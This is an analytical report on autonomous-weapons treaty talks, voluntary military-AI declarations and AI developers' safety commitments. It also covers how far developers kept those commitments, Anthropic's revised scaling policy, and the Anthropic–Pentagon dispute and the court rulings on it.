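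The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty and finishing within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan agency Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

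Russia did most to obstruct the talks. On the first day it objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced delegates to meet informally. Later in the week it demanded changes to passages of the draft report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had not acted in good faith, but that the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States was still unwilling to commit to a binding treaty and proposed spreading any negotiations over five years.

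Several American allies also had doubts. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays The Guardian's account in Romanian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. None of them had voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, and only Turkey had abstained. France also tried to build support for a compromise combining binding and non-binding rules.

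Opponents of a treaty argued that the existing laws of war are enough, because they require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The United States has also argued that autonomous weapons could have benefits such as greater precision. Critics think these governments mainly want to develop the weapons without restrictions. The September amendments support the critics' view, because a government that already intended to have a human check each target would have lost little by leaving the requirement in, though it might still have objected to being the only side in a war that obeyed the requirement.

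Shortly before 5 a.m. on the Saturday, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

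Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called this a significant achievement. Nakamitsu stressed that a binding agreement was still possible, though she conceded that people could view the outcome with optimism or pessimism. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC said that governments had missed an opportunity. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that governments had decided just to talk about the issue for a fourteenth year.

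The previous mandate already required the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The new one requires them to produce the instrument itself and sets a date for recommending its legal form. This is progress, but not much for three years of work, and any government can still block the result in 2028. The ICRC had also used the phrase "missed opportunities" when expressing disappointment with the previous review conference, in 2021. "Postponement" therefore seems a more accurate description of the outcome, at least until the experts produce something that a military power would have to obey.

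### Voluntary promises on military AI

In February 2023, the American State Department launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary alternative for governments that dislike binding rules. Under the declaration, governments should check that military AI is lawful, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, including weapons. The declaration bans nothing and does not require a human to approve each attack.

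More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Russia, China and India had not. The endorsing governments agreed to meet and compare their practices, but no inspectorate checks what they do, and the declaration sets no penalty for ignoring it.

The American government launched the declaration at a summit on military AI in The Hague. That summit was the first of a series, each of which produced its own non-binding statement:

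| Summit | Governments endorsing its statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Russia endorsed none of the three, and the Dutch hosts had not invited it to the first.

By 2026 both the United States and China had stopped signing even statements that created no legal obligations, which suggests that they objected to more than being legally bound. A government may fear that a voluntary statement will become the basis for a treaty, or that critics will quote it after a strike goes wrong. Both fears imply that officials care somewhat about reputation, but they made the governments less willing to promise anything. The drop in endorsements from about 60 to 35 suggests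 that many smaller governments saw less reason to sign once the leading powers had stopped.

### How firmly the public objects

The laws of war give public opinion a formal role in this debate. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience and cite surveys as evidence.

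The political scientist Charli Carpenter found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons among Americans. Her colleague Michael Horowitz then tested how firm it was. Support rose when he told some respondents that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, or that they would protect American troops. He concluded that it was too early to say public opposition showed that the weapons violated the public conscience.

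Carpenter replied that conscience means what people think is moral, whereas Horowitz had asked them to think only about short-term military necessity. Her survey let people explain their answers in their own words, which showed how they weighed ethics against interests. Horowitz answered that many people have no settled view on autonomous weapons, so their open-ended answers can be unstable too. He acknowledged that he had not tested a version in which the weapons worked worse than others, which he expected would have increased opposition. Without any prompting, his respondents opposed autonomous weapons, as hers had.

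Carpenter has the stronger argument about the Martens Clause, since a rule of conscience would be pointless if it stopped applying whenever a weapon was useful. But Horowitz's experiment is a better guide to what would happen politically. A government that wants autonomous weapons will tell its citizens that the weapons save soldiers' lives, probably during a war. Public opposition showed much the same weakness in the atomic weapons survey described earlier, where many Americans accepted a nuclear strike once it was more likely to work.

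Horowitz and Carpenter both surveyed Americans. For *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran one experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected answers in similar ways in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall.

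The similar reactions to risk suggest that campaigners could use the same argument in very different countries, but they don't show that it would influence governments to the same degree. China's leaders control the news and don't face voters, while American voters, as Horowitz notes, know and care little about most foreign policy. Neither public is likely to punish its leaders over the wording of a mandate in Geneva.

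### Whether the veto is to blame

Consensus among 128 governments is hard to reach even when nearly all are willing. If each had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decided independently, all would accept it only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). The consensus rule helps explain why the conference produced such a weak mandate.

But the consensus rule does not explain why the military powers dislike a treaty. Under majority voting, the conference could have ordered negotiations on the first day, without giving Russia and the United States the chance to dilute the mandate. Both could still have refused to sign the resulting treaty and ignored it.

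The majority also has a way to open negotiations despite the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then consults every party and must convene a negotiating conference if a majority, at least 65, agrees. By the same paper's count, 66 parties had already declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, one more than needed. But Article 8 also requires governments to adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so Russia could claim a veto again at the end. Negotiating through the General Assembly would avoid that problem, as would a separate conference like the one that produced the 2008 cluster munitions ban.

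Supporters of a treaty have so far preferred to keep talking in a forum that includes the military powers. Their motive is reasonable, because a treaty among countries without advanced weapons would restrain few of the armies that worry them. Some supporters may also be less committed than their votes suggest. In October, 163 governments supported the resolution, but only a little over 95 spoke up for a treaty in Geneva, and seven proposed to start negotiating one. Dozens of UN members do not belong to the CCW, which accounts for part of the first drop.

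A veto also makes it easier to support a treaty insincerely. Suppose that publicly backing a treaty brings a government 1 unit of approval but would oblige it to join any treaty that results, which would do it 10 units of harm. The government gains by backing the treaty if it thinks the chance of getting one is below 10%. Since Russia is certain to object, the government can easily conclude that the chance is that low.

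This makes China's position hard to interpret. Antena 3 lists China and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol in Geneva or were open to one. Both had abstained in the General Assembly a year earlier. China may have responded to the majority, as it seems to have done over nuclear testing. But it has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, and it defines these so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. It could also leave Russia to obstruct a protocol, much as it once let France take the blame for nuclear tests.

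Majority opinion has so far had its clearest effect on wording. It has not led the United States or Russia to give up a weapon. Both countries could have vetoed the mandate to produce an instrument, but they accepted it. Russia does not seem completely indifferent to opinion, because it spent a week on procedural objections when a plain refusal would have been enough. Its delegates may have wanted to avoid the blame for ending the talks, but they may equally have wanted to keep the subject in the one forum where they have a veto, as Stop Killer Robots suspected in 2023.

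A written proposal under Article 8 would help to separate sincere supporters from the rest. Each party would have to tell the Secretary-General whether it wanted negotiations, knowing that 65 favourable answers would start them even if Russia objected. A yes from China, France or Germany would be much better evidence of a changed position than another vote in New York.

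## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI developers have been much more willing to make promises than governments that dislike limits on autonomous weapons, which have mostly refused to promise anything. Since 2023, most large American developers have publicly committed to testing their most powerful models for dangerous abilities, reporting what they find and protecting the models from theft.

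Supporters of voluntary commitments think they are useful even without an enforcer, because they give critics, customers and regulators something definite to hold a company to. A journalist who notices that a company has published no safety tests has a much better story if the company has promised to publish them.

A promise may also have some legal force under American consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting settlement. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would cover a promise to test a model for its usefulness to terrorists, because a developer could argue that hardly anyone chose its chatbot because of that promise.

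Sceptics say that companies promise what they would do anyway and revise their other promises once keeping them becomes expensive. The first claim is the selection effect described earlier. The second is a bigger problem for company pledges than for treaties, because a company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, without the agreement from other parties that changing a treaty requires.

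### A precedent from the chemical industry

The sceptics' main precedent is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in the late 1980s. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public had come to distrust the whole industry. Members promised to follow common codes on pollution, accidents and transport, but the programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored them.

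Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required plants to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, allowing for each plant's size and industry. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and then improved more slowly than non-members. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

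This is worse than the sceptics' usual claim that promises change nothing. Members may have felt less pressure to clean up because they could point to the programme. But the evidence covers emissions, so it doesn't show whether the programme reduced accidents. The association also made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so many companies may have accepted the codes only to stay in, whereas AI developers signed up one by one. A less encouraging difference is that King and Lenox could check what chemical companies did because the law made the companies report it, and nobody has comparable figures for AI developers.

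The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts used game theory to study when voluntary commitments could work in AI. In their model, described in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), companies race to be first with a powerful technology. A company that skips safety precautions moves faster but risks a disaster in which it would lose what it has gained. Companies copy whichever strategies do best.

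In a hypothetical race, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both test their models, each wins half the time and can expect 50. A company that skips testing while its rival tests wins 80% of the time but has a 20% chance of an accident that destroys the prize, so it can expect 64 (0.8 × 0.8 × 100). If both skip testing, each can expect only 40. Both are better off if both test than if both skip, but each can expect to gain 14 by cheating while its rival tests.

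A penalty of more than 14 for breaking a pledge would remove that temptation. Han and his co-authors found that voluntary commitments led to good outcomes across the short races they modelled, as long as companies that broke their pledges were punished by their rivals or by an institution. They preferred this to punishing all risk-taking, which slows useful work when the danger is small. Punishing only broken pledges leaves a company that has made no pledge free to take the risk.

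Supporters can take some comfort from the model, because it shows that companies need not be forced to join. But its good results depend on penalties that the real pledges lack, and it assumes that someone can tell when a company has broken its pledge.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies agreed to the White House's commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

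1. Test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using outsiders as well as staff.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that anyone who stole a model would need to run it.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish each model's abilities, limits and safety tests.
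7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments are often loosely worded. Companies "commit generally" to protecting children, for example, and agree to "work toward" sharing information. The commitments are also narrow. In the White House text that covered the later signatories, those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's current best. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without having to publish a report on it.

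In May 2024, sixteen companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The companies included Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. Four more joined later. The text listed most of the White House promises as good practice and added a more demanding one. Each company was to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which risks from its models would be intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. If it couldn't keep them below it, it would not develop or release the model at all.

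| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies in 2023, and Apple in 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 eventually |
| Main promise | Test models, secure them and report on them | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline | None | The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025 |
| Outside monitor | None | None, though companies promised some openness towards governments and the public |

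The Seoul commitments, like the White House ones, set no penalty for breaking them. Companies could decide which risks were intolerable, so a company could comply by setting a threshold that no model was likely to reach.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani assessed 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limited access to its model weights to staff who needed it. They used only evidence that each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

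Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and all four settled the rest by discussion. The two scorers used the same rules but still disagreed about one score in four, which Wang and colleagues blame mainly on the vagueness of the promises.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
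| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 52% in the published version. Companies scored lowest on showing that they protected their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, and half of them scored zero.

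Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but many got their scores because they had no models that generate either. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, which was still the highest average for any commitment.

Every company reported what its models could do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

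The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. In Responsible Care, by contrast, members were dirtier than average. The pattern Wang and colleagues suspect would be more encouraging about which companies sign, but it would also support the sceptics' claim that companies promise what they already do.

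These figures measure what companies disclosed, which can differ a good deal from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish evidence, and describing how they guard model weights may help a thief. An average of 52% could mean that companies did 52% of what they promised and disclosed all of it, or that they did 80% and disclosed 65% of that (0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52). The figures could also overstate compliance, because a company could describe a security programme that its staff ignored. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

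The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they made them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, and in particular on what they changed. The information about changes would be more useful, though companies would have an obvious reason to credit the promise for changes they had already planned.

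### Safety reports that came late

The promise to publish safety tests is one of the easier ones to check, because anyone can see whether a report exists. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published a six-page summary 22 days later and a fuller report 12 days after that, by which time it had made the model available to ordinary users for free.

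Google had called the model experimental and said it was meeting its commitments. That August, according to TIME, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Calling a model experimental seems a weak excuse when anyone can use it. But neither set of commitments says how soon a report must follow a release, so Google could claim to have kept its promise even though the report came too late to serve its main purpose. People need to know about a model's dangers when it comes out, and a report that arrives a month later can't affect the decision to release it.

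OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report that April. It said the model was not at the frontier of AI and did not need one. This was a reasonable defence under the White House text, since OpenAI already had stronger models.

xAI had no such defence in July 2025, when it released Grok 4, which it advertised as the most intelligent model in the world, and published no safety report until the following month. Researchers at rival companies criticized the omission in public. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had promised openness about its safety work without promising a report on each model.

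All these companies published something about most of their major models, but they failed to hold releases until the reports were ready. A company that finishes its tests the day before a planned launch can either wait for its staff to write up the results or release the model and publish later, and a rival's upcoming launch adds pressure not to wait.

### Frameworks on paper

The Seoul deadline changed what companies published. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all released safety frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. They might have written frameworks anyway, but they probably wouldn't all have finished in the same ten days by chance. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the eventual signatories.

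Some of these frameworks had little substance. xAI's was a draft that covered only future models. The company said it would produce a revised version within three months, but took about six.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest recent assessment of what the frameworks contain. The institute surveys companies and collects public evidence, in this edition up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then grade the companies on 37 indicators, using the American university grading scale. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

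| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The reviewers complained that even the better frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group. xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to its decisions about releasing models. Z.ai and Mistral had both promised in Seoul to publish full frameworks, but sixteen months after the deadline Z.ai had published none and the institute was still telling Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published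 frameworks either, but neither had signed the Seoul commitments.

Mistral objected to the index's method. It releases many of its models as open weights, which customers can download and alter, and it argued that the index penalizes companies that leave safety controls to the customer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's warning about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral also said that it complied with the European Union's AI law, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*.

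The objection is partly right. Developers can't monitor how customers use a model they have downloaded, so a rating that rewards monitoring will favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. But this can explain only part of Mistral's grade. Z.ai and Alibaba also release many open-weight models and did slightly better. Mistral could have published a framework regardless of how people used its models after release, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told AFP that Mistral had not answered the survey. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer either.

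There are other reasons for caution. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organized in October 2025. A company can lose marks on both without breaking any promise.

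The fall in some grades is also hard to interpret, because the institute had added two indicators since December, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and these alone might have lowered a company's grade. The index is therefore more useful as a record of what companies have published than as a measure of whether they keep their commitments.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now answer it. This is some evidence that companies care about their grades, but answering a survey is much easier than delaying a model.

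### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A promise to stop developing a model is hard for an AI company to keep. Anthropic made one in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this type. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level would require (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would temporarily pause the training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

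Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026, saying it had learned much about the old one's benefits and shortcomings. It dropped its commitment to pause and promised instead to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Sabina Nong, who led the research for the Future of Life Institute's index, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same.

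Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. An Anthropic employee also defended the company in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that it had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this account, people who thought Anthropic could not change its commitments had misread the policy.

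Critics reply that a commitment is worth little if the company drops it when it starts to matter. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable. He also complained that it had changed some requirements earlier when they became inconvenient. In May 2025, for instance, it narrowed its security standard to exclude some attacks by insiders, about a week before releasing the first model it protected under that standard. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change on pausing, and the institute's reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts.

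Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit. In the hypothetical race, a company that tests while its rival does not wins only 20% of the time, and its caution does nothing to stop the rival. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors. People valued the pledge because it seemed to apply even when stopping was expensive. If competition is reason enough to drop the pledge, it would never have made Anthropic pause against its commercial interest.

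Because the policy allowed revision, Anthropic's change was more like Finland's withdrawal from the landmine treaty than a breach. But Finland had to give six months' notice, whereas Anthropic announced its decision and the new policy on the same day. Outsiders can rely very little on rules that a company reserves the right to change at once, even if it wrote them sincerely.

Even so, Mowshowitz credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to develop stronger safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. He adds that California and New York then put the idea of a framework into law. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can still rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days,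 so the law deters a company from quietly ignoring its promise but doesn't prevent open revisions like Anthropic's.

Other companies have also weakened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce any such change. According to Nong, Google DeepMind and Meta both pledged to pause unilaterally and then dropped those pledges completely.

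Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause that everyone joined. The Future of Life Institute notes that none has offered to go first, defined what would trigger a pause, or said who would decide. Companies that each promise to stop once all the others stop can keep that promise forever without any of them stopping. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training in 2026 for their own reasons, but a conditional promise would not have required them to.

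### Which promises companies keep

Companies have mostly kept promises to produce something visible to outsiders that helps the business, or at least does not delay it. They test their models, report what the models can do, and publish frameworks. The rush before the Paris summit suggests that a fixed date helps. It is less clear that these promises changed much, because a company selling a powerful model to banks and hospitals would have tested it anyway.

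Companies have a worse record on promises that use up internal resources. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The pledge was unusually precise, but only insiders could check whether OpenAI was keeping it, and outsiders learned of the shortfall mainly from former employees. Promises to protect model weights are also hard to check from outside, and after three years the public still can't tell which companies keep them.

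Restrictions on military customers have a mixed record. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Yet in February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than lift its limits on using its model for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is the best example of an AI developer keeping a promise at a clear financial loss, and it is hard to explain as a choice the company would have made for profit anyway.

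Anthropic may have kept one promise and dropped the other because of how much it stood to lose by keeping each. It could survive without the contract, and refusing it may have pleased staff and other customers. Pausing for a year and falling behind its rivals might have ended its position as a leading developer. The limits on military use were also narrow. After reports linked Anthropic's technology to a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He said such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

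## When has public pressure changed what AI developers do?

A company can lose staff and customers within days of a scandal, so its critics have leverage they rarely have over a government. But AI developers also face pressure from the American government, which buys their models and can restrict their sale. In 2026 it pressed them to accept fewer limits on military use.

### Google and Project Maven

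In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. In emails that September, which The New York Times later published, one of Google's senior scientists advised colleagues not to mention AI when they announced the contract, because weaponized AI would be "red meat to the media". So Google was worried about its reputation well before anyone protested, and at first it kept its role quiet.

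Most of Google's staff learned in early 2018 of the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. That April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen later resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told employees the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The company said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as training and cybersecurity.

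No law required Google to give up its part of the Pentagon's Project Maven, and no test had shown that the software was faulty. Managers told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, although leaked emails discussed much larger future sums. Staff pressure is the best explanation for Google's decision, since AI experts were scarce and could easily have found work with a rival. The protest changed what Google did but didn't stop the project, because other companies took over Google's part.

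Google's pledge not to build certain kinds of AI lasted six years and eight months. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. By 2022 it had won a share of the successor contract. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel's government. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the list of things it would not build, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead the global competition in AI.

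Google's rivals had already moved in the same direction. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence agencies that November. Google had also laid off 12,000 people in 2023, which probably made its remaining staff less confident about threatening to leave. Human rights groups criticized Google for deleting the promise, but the company faced nothing like the staff revolt that had won it in 2018.

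### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic faced pressure to drop an earlier promise. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

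The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, the American radio station WFMD reported. So the two sides were mostly arguing about whether a supplier may decide how the military uses its product. The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because an army can't easily plan around a tool whose maker might object to an operation. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

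The court record includes emails that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged with a senior Pentagon official over three months. He argued in them that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law. He said much the same publicly in a January essay and a February interview with The New York Times. Since he took the same position in private, he probably wasn't holding out just to please an audience, but his public statements would have made it embarrassing to back down.

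On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, or invoke a law that could compel it to comply. Amodei answered on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then declared it a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

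### Customers, and OpenAI's contract

Many customers sided with Anthropic. The day after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On the night of the ban, OpenAI had announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day.

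OpenAI said its contract ruled out the same two uses. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and the limits OpenAI published relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He announced an amendment under which the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

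OpenAI's amendment to its military contract is one of the clearest cases of public pressure changing an AI developer's conduct, because it came so soon after the outcry and no court, law or test result prompted it. OpenAI's own staff were also unhappy, so pressure from customers may not have been the only cause. But the amendment changed the wording of a contract, and outsiders cannot check how the military uses the model. Even Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its limits on that use by technical means.

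Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or up to $100 million a year. About 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in as much, so grateful customers could plausibly have replaced that revenue. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars as other customers cancelled. Replacing $1 billion a year would take more than four million subscribers at the same price.

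### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to label it a risk. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under one procurement law | The designation under another procurement law |
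| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it and gave it no hearing first | Restrictions on Claude could make it unreliable for the military, whatever Anthropic's motive |
| What the government may still do | Choose another supplier | Remove Claude from Pentagon systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

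In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government also undermined its case by continuing to negotiate with the company it called a danger. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models in June, then lifted them a few weeks later after the two sides agreed on safeguards.

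The appeals court accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions". It still thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

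The majority's reasoning could discourage other developers from making similar promises. If the law depends on what a supplier does, regardless of why, any company that builds limits into a model it sells to the Pentagon risks the same label. Anthropic made roughly this argument on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

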